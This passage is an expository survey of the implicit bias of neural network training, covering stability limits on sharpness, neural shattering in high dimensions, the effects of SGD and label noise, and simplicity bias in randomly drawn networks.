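where s is the average squared input along the direction of b. For two layers and s = 1 this is 2‖b‖, the same bound as before. For a slope of 10 it is 20 with two layers and about 630 with ten. In their experiments, training failed once the step size exceeded roughly the value at which no minimum could be stable.

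They also proved that gradient flow from suitable small random weights ends within a constant factor of the lowest possible sharpness. The constant depends on the data but not on the network's width or depth. The theorem assumes more examples than input dimensions, so all the minima compute the same function. In this case, a preference for flat minima affects which weights are chosen without changing the network's predictions.

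### Stable functions of one input

When many functions fit the data, a step-size limit can exclude some of them and leave others. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry (2021), in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability*, worked out what it excludes for ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and biases. They call an interpolating function stable if at least one weight setting that computes it is a stable minimum. For the loss (1/2n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², every stable function whose kinks avoid the training inputs satisfies

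∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − 1/2.

The weight g(x) depends only on the training inputs. For the inputs to the right of x, let p be their share of all the inputs, r their average distance from x, and m their mean. Then g(x) is the smaller of p²·r·√(1 + m²) and the same quantity calculated for the inputs to the left of x. Beyond the outermost training inputs, g is zero.

The proof extends the inequality v² + w² ≥ 2|vw|. At a perfect fit, the Hessian is the average over the examples of ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is at least the squared length of the average gradient. The output bias contributes 1 to this squared length, because raising it by some amount raises every output by the same amount.

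A hidden neuron with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v contributes to the average gradient only through the examples on which it is active. If p, r and m describe those examples, the average derivative in v is |w|pr, and the derivatives in w and the neuron's bias together have length |v|p√(1 + m²). The sum of the two squares is at least twice their product, 2|vw|·p²r√(1 + m²), and |vw| is the size of the neuron's slope change. Adding up the neurons gives

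sharpness ≥ 1 + 2∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx

for every weight setting that computes f. Stability requires a sharpness of at most 2/η, which gives the theorem. It also holds for SGD, because the expected weights follow the gradient descent steps near the minimum, so 2/η is still a necessary limit.

For many inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, we can calculate how large a single kink can be before the theorem excludes it:

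| Position of the kink | Weight g | Largest slope change, η = 0.1 | Largest slope change, η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 68 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 486 | 77 |
| 0.9 | 0.00017 | 55,100 | 8,700 |

Raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.5 tightens the limit about sixfold everywhere, but the limit is still about 800 times looser at 0.9 than at the centre. A right-facing neuron with its kink at 0.9 is active on only 5% of the inputs, and those inputs lie on average 0.05 from the kink. The neuron can therefore bend the function sharply without much affecting the average gradient. A kink past the last training input need not change any training output, so stability does not limit it.

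Unlike the results on minimum-norm functions, this theorem holds for any initialization and doesn't assume that training finds small weights. However, it only narrows the set of possible functions and doesn't determine which one training will reach. The restriction on kinks also matters, because very smooth piecewise linear fits tend to have kinks exactly at training inputs, and the loss isn't twice differentiable when they do. Mulayoff and colleagues proved a second bound for that case, under a slightly stronger notion of stability. This bound has an extra term that grows with the number of neurons beyond those the function needs, and the term is small only if that surplus is small compared with the number of examples.

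The experiments agreed with the theory. Starting from the same weights, gradient descent with larger steps found smoother functions, especially near the centre of the data. In one run, tripling the step size when training was close to a perfect fit made the loss shoot up, and training eventually settled at a different, smoother fit. At the largest step size tested, the function was flat in the middle but still had large bends outside the range of the data.

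### Neural shattering

With one input, the weakly controlled region is a small part of the data range. With many inputs it can contain most of the data. Liang, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality*, studied inputs drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. The weight on a neuron's crease at distance t from the centre is roughly

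(1 − t)^(d + 2).

The exponent is 3 for one input and 12 for ten. With ten inputs, a crease halfway to the surface has a weight about 4,000 times smaller than one through the centre. Without a perfect fit, the bound has an additional term proportional to the square root of the training loss.

Because this control is weak, a single neuron can fit a few points near the surface. If its crease lies at distance 1 − ε² from the centre, the neuron is active only on a small cap of the ball, and its output needs a slope of 1/ε² to reach 1 at the top of the cap. The weight on the crease is about ε^(2d + 4), so the neuron adds only about ε^(2d + 2) to the quantity that stability limits.

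In high dimensions, many such caps fit on the ball without overlapping, about ε^(−(d − 1)) of them. Together they add only about ε^(d + 3), so we can choose a bump or a dip on each cap independently and stay within the stability bound. A learner can tell whether a cap has a bump or a dip only from examples in that cap, and each cap contains about ε^(d + 1) of the inputs. With far fewer than ε^(−(d + 1)) examples, most caps contain none. Guessing wrong on these caps gives an average squared error of about ε², because the caps together hold about that share of the inputs.

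With n examples, this gives a worst-case error of order n^(−2/(d + 1)). Liang and colleagues proved that the same rate is a lower bound on the worst gap between training and test error among stable networks. They also proved an upper bound of order n^(−1/(2d + 2)), ignoring logarithms, so flatness implies generalization given enough examples. Halving the lower bound requires about 45 times as many examples for d = 10 and about 47 million times as many for d = 50.

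For networks with small weights, the gap shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/4) in any dimension, so halving this upper bound takes 16 times as many examples. A penalty on the weight norm counts the full slope of each cap neuron, 1/ε², wherever its crease lies. Comparing exponents shows an advantage for small weights only when d is above 7, because in lower dimensions the lower bound for stable networks shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4).

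Liang and colleagues also trained networks to test whether gradient descent finds such functions, which a worst-case bound doesn't show. The networks had 2,048 hidden neurons and were trained on 512 examples of a linear function of ten inputs, with noise of variance 1. With a step size of 0.9, the sharpness oscillated around the limit of 2.2. Neurons ended up active on at most about 10% of the examples, but their weights remained large, a pattern the researchers call neural shattering. The squared error against the noiseless target was about 1.1, so the network had essentially memorized the noise. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, the error was about 0.055.

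That comparison changes the step size and the weight decay together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of flatness. A separate experiment with five inputs is more informative because it varied the step size while keeping the product of step size and training time fixed. Larger steps left more neurons active on only a few examples, and the weights of the neurons that stayed active grew.

### How the data can help

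Shattering is easiest when the examples are near the surface. If they lie exactly on a sphere, flatness may not prevent a network from memorizing its labels. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025) proved in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* that, for any n distinct points on the unit sphere and any labels of size at most B, some network with at most n hidden neurons fits every label with a sharpness of at most 1 + (B² + 2)/n.

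The construction gives each example its own neuron, active only on that example. It sets the neuron's outgoing weight to +1 or −1 and scales the incoming weights so that the neuron outputs the right value. The squared gradient through this neuron is at most B² + 2 on its own example and zero on the others, so its average over n examples is at most (B² + 2)/n. The output bias adds 1 to the sharpness bound. With 1,000 examples and labels between −1 and 1, even random ones, the sharpness is at most 1.003, low enough for a step size of 1.99.

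Moving the data towards the centre makes such isolation harder. For distributions in which the share of data within ε of the surface is about ε^α, they found a lower bound on the worst generalization gap of order n^(−2α/(d − 1 + 2α)). With ten inputs (d = 10), this bound shrinks at a rate of about n^(−0.02) for α = 0.1 and n^(−0.53) for α = 5, so concentrating the data near the centre can help a great deal.

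Low-dimensional structure in the inputs also helps. If the inputs come from a mixture of m-dimensional balls in a larger space, the gap shrinks at least as fast as about n^(−1/(2m + 4)), whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. For example, if the inputs lie on a line, a neuron can make a kink at only one point on that line, however its hyperplane is tilted in the surrounding space. The neuron therefore often can't be active on one example without being active on many others.

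One experiment compared inputs on a sphere with inputs on a union of 20 lines, using 50 inputs and the same network and training procedure. On the sphere, the trained network's error against the noiseless target was 1.02, about the variance of the noise, and most neurons were active on fewer than 10% of the examples. On the lines, the error was 0.07 and many neurons were active on 10% to 40% of the examples. Results on handwritten digits were more like those on the lines. With 30,000 inputs and noisy labels from the same target function, training on random Gaussian inputs soon fitted the noise, while training on digit images resisted fitting it for tens of thousands of steps. The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer, and real images lie near low-dimensional sets only approximately.

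### Does sharpness predict generalization?

Several researchers have tried to make sharpness independent of rescaling. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) applies the minimization used above to the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Adaptive sharpness instead measures each change to a weight relative to the weight's size. In the two-weight network, the minimum sharpness is 2|a| and the adaptive sharpness is 2a². Neither depends on how the product is split between v and w, but the first grows linearly with the steepness of the function and the second grows quadratically. For a slope of 6, the first is 12 and the second is 72. Requiring invariance therefore leaves many possible measures, none of which is guaranteed to predict test error.

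Earlier evidence on ordinary sharpness was fairly encouraging. *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021) cites a 2019 comparison of more than 40 measures in which those based on sharpness predicted generalization best. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that adaptive sharpness did not correlate well with generalization in more modern settings. It mostly followed training choices such as the learning rate, which helped generalization in some set-ups and hurt it in others. In several cases, sharper minima did better on data from a different distribution. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (2023) also found no significant correlation between generalization and relative flatness, another invariant measure.

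Newer measures have had better results in the papers that propose them. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) measures sharpness using the entropy of the Hessian's eigenvalues and reports a strong correlation with generalization. This measure is invariant to rescaling layers but not to nonlinear changes of coordinates. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) measures curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix, which natural gradient descent also uses. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, this measure tracked generalization across optimizers, batch sizes and learning rates in ways that ordinary sharpness did not. It is invariant under any smooth change of coordinates in theory, but the estimate used in the experiments is not exactly invariant. Earlier measures also looked good at first, so independent tests on larger models would be more convincing.

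One possible reason for the mixed results is that a limit on sharpness affects some examples more than others. In *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*, Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cars from trucks and split each run in two when it reached the edge of stability. One copy kept its step size, and the other halved it and so left the edge for a while. After equal training time (step size times number of steps), the copy at the edge had learned more about unusual and mislabelled images and less about typical images and those near the boundary between the classes.

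The examples that benefited were those whose gradients pointed along the sharpest direction and stayed large. On the harder task of telling cats from dogs, images near the class boundary met both conditions, and staying at the edge made the network more robust to small adversarial changes to them. When Kwag and colleagues made the artificial outliers more extreme, the outliers dominated the sharpest direction and the robustness advantage reversed. They ran these robustness tests with a single random seed, so the reversal is preliminary.

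## What does the noise in stochastic gradient descent add?

Limits on sharpness apply even when every step uses the whole training set. SGD's random batches add gradient noise. This noise is the difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient, and it averages to zero.

If the loss on example i is ½(f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ)², its gradient is the error f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ times ∇f(xᵢ; θ). At an interpolating solution every error is zero, so every batch gives a zero gradient and SGD stops. Batch noise can therefore influence which interpolating solution SGD reaches, but it cannot move the weights from one to another.

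The direction of the noise depends on ∇f, and therefore on the parametrization. In a linear model, ∇f is the input, so SGD from zero ends at the same solution as gradient descent. In a diagonal network, the derivative of f with respect to each weight is proportional to that weight, so the noise multiplies the weights by random factors.

### Sparser solutions in diagonal networks

In the two-layer diagonal network, with b = w₊² − w₋² and all weights starting at α, gradient flow keeps the product of w₊ and w₋ at α². A finite step multiplies one weight by 1 − s and the other by 1 + s, where s depends on the step size and the current errors. The product is multiplied by 1 − s², so it shrinks whatever the sign of s. If s is 0.1 in one step and −0.1 in the next, the ratio of the two weights is unchanged after both steps, but their product has fallen by about 2%. So even when the noise cancels out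 in the ratio, it leaves the weights where a smaller α would have put them.

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, turned this effect into a theorem. They modelled SGD as a continuous random process with closely matching noise. For small enough step sizes, this process converges with high probability to an interpolating solution that minimizes the same function Q as gradient flow, but with a smaller starting scale for each coefficient:

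α_∞ = α·exp(−2ηm ∫L dt).

Here m is the mean square of the corresponding feature in the training data, L is a quarter of the mean squared error, and the integral runs over all of training. When the loss falls more slowly, the integral is larger and Q is closer to the ℓ1 norm. We cannot use the formula to predict the solution, because the integral depends on the random path that training takes.

The proof describes training as mirror descent with a changing potential, which is Q with the current, shrunken scale. The noise enters through ∇Q. Every noisy step is still a weighted sum of training inputs, so the earlier KKT argument applies to the final potential. The argument would fail if the noise were equally strong in all directions.

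The experiments used 40 training examples with 100 features, of which five mattered. SGD reached a lower validation loss than gradient descent from the same starting scale. Pesme and colleagues then computed α_∞ from an SGD run and started gradient descent from that value. Gradient descent converged to nearly the same solution as SGD, which is good evidence for the mechanism in this model. They expect SGD's advantage to disappear as α grows and training approaches the kernel regime, because the loss integral seems to go to zero.

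They call the benefit of noise systematic, but judging by the formula, this may need qualifying when features differ in mean square. Noise reduces the starting scale more for features with a larger mean square, which penalizes their coefficients more heavily. In the experiments, all features had the same variance, so the reduction was nearly even.

### Finite steps and more layers

The factor 1 − s² comes from taking finite steps, so it also appears in full-batch gradient descent, which has no randomness. In their October 2026 analysis of diagonal networks with D layers, Bartolomaeus and Rauhut write each step of stochastic or full-batch gradient descent as a mirror descent step with a fixed potential plus a correction of order η². The corrections add up to a shift in the starting point. Training reaches the interpolating solution with the smallest Bregman divergence from the shifted starting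 point, and the parameter that describes the shift is at most proportional to the largest step size.

Their theorem places two upper limits on the step size. The first prevents any weight from changing by more than a fraction 1/(2D) per step, or 25% for two layers. The second ensures that each step reduces the Bregman divergence to a chosen interpolating solution. This limit depends on the solution's norm, which is unknown before training. The step sizes must also stay above a positive constant. In simulations, gradient descent still converged with steps larger than these limits. The SGD theorem covers only networks with non-negative coefficients, though the same method should extend to the general case.

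Bartolomaeus and Rauhut are more cautious about sparsity than Pesme and colleagues. The corrections are largest for coefficients with large gradients, which tend to be the ones the final solution uses. In deeper networks, this increases the penalty on those coefficients in the ℓ1 problem that approximates the limit. This objection is convincing for full-batch training but seems weaker for SGD, because single examples also produce sizable gradients for irrelevant features, and these cancel only on average. The starting scales of used and unused features should then shrink by similar amounts, as in the formula for α_∞.

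### Label noise keeps the weights moving

Suppose that at every step we add δ or −δ, chosen at random, to the target. This label noise leaves the average target unchanged, but the errors are no longer zero when the model fits the original targets.

The neuron with weights v = 3 and w = 2 outputs 6 on the input 1. We train it on the target 6 with step size 0.01 and δ = 1. Since v² + w² = 13, each step removes about 13% of the output's deviation from 6. As before, each step also multiplies v² − w² by 1 − η²g², where g is the current error. Without noise, g goes to zero and the difference stops changing. With label noise, g² stays near 1, so the difference falls by about 0.01% per step, from 5 to about 1.8 after 10,000 steps. The output keeps fluctuating around 6 while the weights drift towards (√6, √6), the flattest setting for this function. Halving the step size doubles the number of steps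 needed to correct the output and quadruples the number needed for the drift.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, found this separation of timescales in general networks. Let z be the displacement from the set of minima along a direction of curvature κ. One step changes z to (1 − ηκ)z plus a random kick. Label noise kicks the weights along ∇f, so the variance of the kick is η²δ²κ. Sharper directions receive larger kicks but also pull the weights back harder. These two effects cancel, so the variance of z settles at about ηδ²/2 in every curved direction.

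The weights thus form a small cloud around a minimum. Averaging ½κz² over the cloud and adding up the directions gives an average loss of

(ηδ²/4) × (trace of the Hessian),

where the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. Along the set of minima nothing pulls the weights back, so they slide towards places where the cloud's average loss is lower. Each step moves them by η²δ²/4 times the gradient of the trace, and a noticeable move takes about 1/η² steps.

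Blanc and colleagues proved a local version of this, covering η^(−1.6) steps, over which the trace decreases by order η^0.4. For η = 0.001, that is about 63,000 steps and a decrease of order 0.06. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extended the analysis to the full 1/η² steps. They track the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights, instead of the weights themselves. This minimum is unaffected by the fast fluctuations, and as η goes to zero its path approaches a smooth descent of the trace. They assume that the minima form a smooth surface on which the Hessian has constant rank.

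Their theorem also covers other kinds of noise, which change the drift. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the weights move randomly along the set of minima, with a drift that lowers the sum of the *logarithms* of the nonzero eigenvalues.

### What the drift does to the function

For the squared loss with a factor of ½, the Hessian trace at a perfect fit is the average of ‖∇f(xᵢ; θ)‖² over the training examples. In a model that is linear in its weights, this average is constant, so there is no drift. In the two-weight neuron, the drift changes the weights but not the function, while in a diagonal network it changes both. Li and colleagues worked out where the drift ends in the diagonal network.

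The trace there is 4Σ mⱼ(w₊ⱼ² + w₋ⱼ²), where mⱼ is the mean square of feature j. Its smallest value for given coefficients is 4Σ mⱼ|bⱼ|, a weighted ℓ1 norm. They proved that the drift reaches the minimum of this norm from almost any starting weights, even very large ones. If r of d features matter and the inputs are standard Gaussian or random signs, on the order of r log d examples are enough to recover the true coefficients. In the kernel regime, gradient descent on n examples has an expected error of at least 1 − n/d times the squared length of the true coefficients. With 1,000 Gaussian examples and 10,000 features, this lower bound is 90% of the error of always predicting zero. Label noise removes the need for small starting weights, but training must continue for about 1/η² steps after the data are fitted. The step size must also be below a threshold that the theorem leaves unspecified.

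The weights mⱼ can change which features the network uses. In the running example, with input (1, 2) and target 5, they are 1 and 4. The weighted norm |b₁| + 4|b₂| is 5 at (5, 0) and 10 at (0, 2.5), so label noise takes the network to (5, 0). Without noise, a small initialization leads towards (0, 2.5). Both solutions are sparse, but on the input (1, 0) they predict 5 and 0 respectively. Lowering the Hessian trace favours sparse coefficients here, but which feature it selects again depends on the units of the inputs.

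Blanc and colleagues also studied ReLU networks with one input, one hidden layer and an extra linear unit. They showed that at a local minimum of the trace, the function switches between bending upwards and bending downwards as few times as the data allow. To show this, they had to treat the derivative of the ReLU at its kink as zero. The linear spline, the parabola and the one-kink function that fitted the four points earlier all bend only downwards, so this property does not determine the function. In their experiments on 12 points, training with label noise nevertheless led ten different random starts to similar, nearly piecewise linear functions, while five random starts without label noise gave five visibly different functions.

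The effect was larger in matrix sensing, which reconstructs a matrix from random weighted sums of its entries. The unknown 100 × 100 matrix had rank 5, and the estimate was UUᵀ, with U starting at the identity matrix. Training error went to zero with and without label noise, but test error went to zero only with the noise, and took much longer to do so. In this model the average trace is proportional to the nuclear norm of UUᵀ, and a small nuclear norm favours low rank.

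### Different weights for one function

Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, isolated the part of the drift that does not change the function. They trained the linear network (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x to output its input x, with random noise added to each target. Each identity matrix I is a skip connection, which passes its input along unchanged. Setting both weight matrices to zero solves the task, as does any other pair for which I + W₂ is the inverse of I + W₁.

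With a single input, the first layer multiplies by a = 1 + W₁, so the second layer must multiply by 1/a to fit the data perfectly. For unit noise, the average squared gradient norm on one example is then 4(a² + 1/a²), which is 8 at a = 1 and 17 at a = 2. In the experiments, SGD quickly found a perfect solution, then drifted along the set of perfect solutions until it reached a = 1 or a = −1, where this quantity is smallest.

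To predict the result for larger networks, they minimized the entropic loss, which is the ordinary loss plus η/4 times the average squared norm of the batch gradient. The extra term accounts to first order for finite steps and random batches. If the label noise is equally strong in every output, they predicted that I + W₁ is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths. If output i has noise variance λᵢ, the first layer should stretch the corresponding direction by a factor a equal to the fourth root of λᵢ, because that value minimizes a² + λᵢ/a². Multiplying the noise variance by sixteen therefore doubles the stretch, and the second layer undoes the stretch.

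Networks with 16 inputs followed this law closely. Weight decay pulled the stretches towards 1 but didn't remove the pattern. On the set of perfect solutions, the Hessian trace of the ordinary loss is smallest when every stretch is 1, so solutions that follow the law are not the flattest. Only noise with a suitable shape therefore favours a small Hessian trace.

Arditi and colleagues then wrote each weight matrix as a product AB, which doesn't change the functions the network can represent. The gradient of each factor now contains the other factor, so the gradient noise vanishes when all the factors are zero. SGD drove W₁ and W₂ to zero even without weight decay.

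A function-space account cannot distinguish any of these outcomes. Every solution computes the identity, so every penalty on functions gives them the same value.

The entropic loss remains a heuristic for SGD because no one has proved that training converges to its minimizers. Its predictions were less accurate when the inputs and the label noise varied most in different directions.

### Symmetry and noise together

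Multiplying u by a constant and dividing v by the same constant leaves the coefficient w = uv unchanged, and gradient flow conserves u² − v². In *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) use this pairing of a symmetry with a conserved quantity as a general way to describe the bias of SGD. Finite noisy steps shrink u² − v² to zero as long as the gradients persist and the steps are not too large. Near the balanced lines u = ±v, the parameter volume corresponding to each coefficient is proportional to 1/|w|, which they interpret as a penalty of log|w|.

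The shrinkage follows directly from the update rule, but the logarithmic penalty also requires assuming that the coefficient changes much faster than u² − v² and that the volume reflects how strongly training favours a coefficient. The label-noise theorem for diagonal networks derives its penalty from the dynamics and gives a multiple of |w|. Both penalties favour small coefficients, but the logarithmic one does so far more strongly near zero.

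Aladrah and colleagues also reverse the procedure by starting with a desired bias and designing a parametrization to produce it. To favour coefficients of −1 and 1, they set w = ½v(3u² − v² + 3). Both derivatives of w vanish at (u, v) = (0, 1) and (0, −1), where w is 1 and −1, so SGD stops there whatever the loss. In simulations where the task was to recover binary interactions between spins, the model performed about as well as one with a tuned explicit penalty.

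### Does training need the noise?

Noise can improve how well a trained network generalizes. In *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) began with networks that classified all their training examples correctly but generalized poorly. SGD with randomly flipped labels reached the test accuracy of ordinary SGD when it started from a solution found by full-batch training, and came within 1% of that accuracy when it started from a deliberately bad solution.

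Other experiments suggested that random batches are unnecessary. In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2022), Geiping and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. SGD reached about 95.7% test accuracy. Full-batch training reached about the same accuracy when they trained for longer, limited the size of the gradients and added an explicit penalty on the gradient norm. The poor full-batch results that people had blamed on missing noise were therefore at least partly due to tuning.

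The penalty resembles the extra term in the entropic loss, which matters for interpreting this result. The average squared norm of a batch gradient is the squared norm of the full gradient plus a variance term inversely proportional to the batch size. Full-batch gradient descent already has the full-gradient term, and an explicit penalty can strengthen it. The experiment shows that a designed penalty can replace random batches on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show how much of SGD's own accuracy comes from its noise.

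Researchers have since learned more about when noise should matter than about how much it matters in large networks. When a model can fit a fixed dataset exactly, batch noise vanishes as the errors do, and in diagonal networks its total effect depends on the integral of the loss over training. Arditi and colleagues instead drew fresh examples with noisy targets at every step, so the gradient noise never vanished and even a drift of order η² per step had time to reshape the weights.

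## Do simple functions fill more of parameter space?

The theory so far tracks how the weights change during training. Another approach skips training, draws the weights at random and counts how often the network computes each function.

The model f(x) = w₁w₂w₃x, in which each weight is 0 or 1, can compute only two functions, zero and the identity. Of the eight weight settings, seven contain a zero and give the zero function, and only (1, 1, 1) gives the identity. Picking one of the two functions at random gives the zero function with probability 1/2, but picking the weights at random gives it with probability 7/8. Both functions fit the training example x = 0 with target 0, so it doesn't change these probabilities. Only the identity fits the example x = 1 with target 1, so that example raises the identity's probability to 1 whichever way we pick.

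### Sampling random networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues ran the same count on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons and one binary output. The network has 128 possible inputs, so each function is a string of 128 output bits. There are 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10³⁸ such strings, and the network can express almost all of them.

They drew up to ten billion random weight settings. Some functions appeared over and over, whereas if every function were equally likely, that many draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The r-th most frequent function had a probability close to 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the most frequent function has a probability of about 1.1% and the rarest about 3 × 10⁻⁴¹, a spread of 39 orders of magnitude. Ten billion draws can measure at most the first ten orders of magnitude, so the rest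 is extrapolation.

They measured each function's complexity by compressing its string of outputs with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which adds a word to its dictionary for each new pattern it finds. The complexity is log₂128 = 7 times the number of words, averaged over reading the string forwards and backwards. A constant string gets the minimum value of 7. The alternating string 101010… also has low complexity, although half its bits are ones. All the frequent functions had low complexity, and other measures, such as the length of the shortest Boolean formula, gave similar results.

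### Why frequent functions have short descriptions

The explanation comes from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, who studied maps as varied as RNA folding and a model of financial trading. Let P(f) be the probability that random weights compute f. At most 1/P(f) functions can be as probable as f, or the probabilities would add up to more than 1. We can therefore describe f with a program that lists all functions in order of probability, followed by the position of f in the list. A function with probability 1/1,000 is among the first thousand, so its position takes about 10 bits. If the program is short, every probable function has a short description. Conversely, a function without a short description must be improbable:

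P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that outputs f. No algorithm can compute this length exactly for every f, so researchers estimate it using compression. The constants a > 0 and b depend on the map but not on f, so the bound falls exponentially as K(f) increases.

The argument needs several conditions:

- The map from weights to functions must itself have a short description.
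- It must be nonlinear.
- There must be many possible functions, and far more weight settings than functions.
- The map must not mostly produce strings like the digits of π, which have a short description but look random to a compression algorithm.

Dingle and colleagues tested a map that violates the first condition. It multiplies a binary string by a 32 × 32 matrix of random signs and keeps only the signs of the results. Some outputs were far more frequent than others, but the frequent ones were no simpler than the rare ones, because describing this map means listing its 1,024 random entries.

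Neural networks meet the first condition when they have many inputs. The program that evaluates a network barely gets longer as inputs are added, while a typical function of n binary inputs takes 2ⁿ bits to write down. With seven inputs, that is only 128 bits, and the program is probably longer. The Boolean experiment therefore supports the bound in a range where the argument does not prove it.

The bound also doesn't show that any bias exists, because a map that gave every function the same probability would satisfy it. A simple function can still be rare under the bound. Dingle and colleagues expect the bound to be close for most random draws but loose for many individual functions. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) explains that both can hold because outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Since few inputs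 are simple, these outputs have little total probability.

### Rare complex functions can still dominate

Even if each simple function is much more probable than each complex one, a random network may not usually compute a simple function, because there are many more complex functions. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly like 2ᴷ. If P(f) falls like 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If P(f) falls only like 2^(−0.9K), the functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as probable as those of complexity 20.

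Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, used this sensitivity to test whether the bias matters for generalization. They varied the standard deviation σ of the random weights in ten-layer networks with tanh activations. At σ = 1, the functions at each level of complexity had nearly the same total probability. At σ = 8, complex functions together had most of the probability, although the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function.

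They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors on them. The σ = 8 networks generalized much worse on simple targets, and both kinds did poorly on very complex ones. Larger σ also raised the test error on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

Changing σ changes the starting point of training as well as the frequencies of functions, and in diagonal networks the starting scale alone changed the solution. Mingard and colleagues partly answer this. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is 0.1% for ε = 0.1 and m = 64. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions and multiplied it by the level's total probability under random weights. The product predicted the main features of how complex the trained networks were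 at both values of σ, although it uses no information about gradients. They accept that SGD may add useful biases of its own, particularly by learning features, and think such biases probably contribute much of the recent progress in large models.

### Architectures without the preference

The preference for simple functions depends on the architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) drew random weights for many networks with two inputs, evaluated each network on a grid and measured the average frequency of the resulting pattern. Random ReLU networks computed smooth, low-frequency functions at every depth and weight scale they tried. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, the frequency rose steeply with depth and weight scale. Skip connections lowered the frequency, layers that multiply signals together raised it, and width had no effect. Layer normalization,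 which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size, made the result independent of the weight scale.

They also built an architecture with no preference for low frequencies. It adds up sine waves of fixed frequencies, and its weights set the amplitude and phase of each wave. With random weights, its output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train this network, but it is practically useless on new inputs.

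A preference for simplicity can also hurt generalization. Teney and colleagues trained networks on labels that depended on a sum of integers modulo a small number, which makes the target oscillate quickly. ReLU networks fitted the training data perfectly but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations generalized after the researchers tuned the scale of the networks' signals.

These results extend to sequences to some degree. GPT-2 with random weights produces fairly compressible text, and replacing its activation function with tanh or sine makes the text less compressible.

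### Does SGD choose functions by volume?

These frequencies bear on trained networks only if training chooses among the fits roughly in proportion to their volume. If it does, a classical theorem limits the test error. Let P(S) be the probability that random weights fit all m training examples. If we choose at random among the weights that fit, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, the average test error ε satisfies

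−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)]/(m − 1).

Valle Pérez and colleagues evaluated this bound for convolutional networks with 10,000 training images sorted into two classes. For handwritten digits, the bound was 13.4% and the trained networks' error was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10, the bound was 48.5%, barely below the 50% error expected from guessing, and the networks' error was 32%. A bound of 13.4% corresponds to a P(S) of roughly 10⁻⁶²⁰, which is far larger than 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, the average probability of a labelling of 10,000 images.

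In a linear model, gradient descent can match random sampling exactly. In the running example, where b₁ + 2b₂ = 5, suppose both starting weights come from a standard Gaussian distribution. Gradient descent changes only the component along (1, 2), so the perpendicular component stays random. Random sampling draws weights from the same distribution and keeps only those that fit, which also fixes the component along (1, 2) and leaves the perpendicular component random. Both procedures therefore give the same distribution of solutions. They match because gradient descent moves to the nearest solution, so its bias still matters even when the two agree. Very wide networks behave much like linear models, so we should expect some agreement there too.

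Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the comparison for realistic architectures. In one experiment they trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell even digits from odd, using 10,000 training images. They defined a function by its labels on 100 test images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ possible functions. To estimate how often SGD finds each one, they trained a million networks from random starts and stopped each as soon as it fitted the training data.

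The comparison also needs the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that random weights compute f given that they fit the training data. If f fits the data, this is P(f)/P(S). Random weights would almost never fit the data, so Mingard and colleagues used an approximation. The outputs of an infinitely wide random network follow a joint Gaussian distribution, known as a Gaussian process. They conditioned this distribution on the training labels and sampled from it. This works directly for the squared loss, which treats the labels as the numbers −1 and 1. The usual classification loss required a further approximation, which made the estimates less accurate.

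With the squared loss, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. For comparison, the average function has probability 10⁻³⁰. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. Other architectures, datasets and optimizers, including Adam, gave broadly similar results.

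The agreement is real but may be less surprising than it appears. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the frequency of a labelling is roughly the product of the separate rates for each image. Much of the agreement therefore arises because both methods misclassify the same few images at similar rates.

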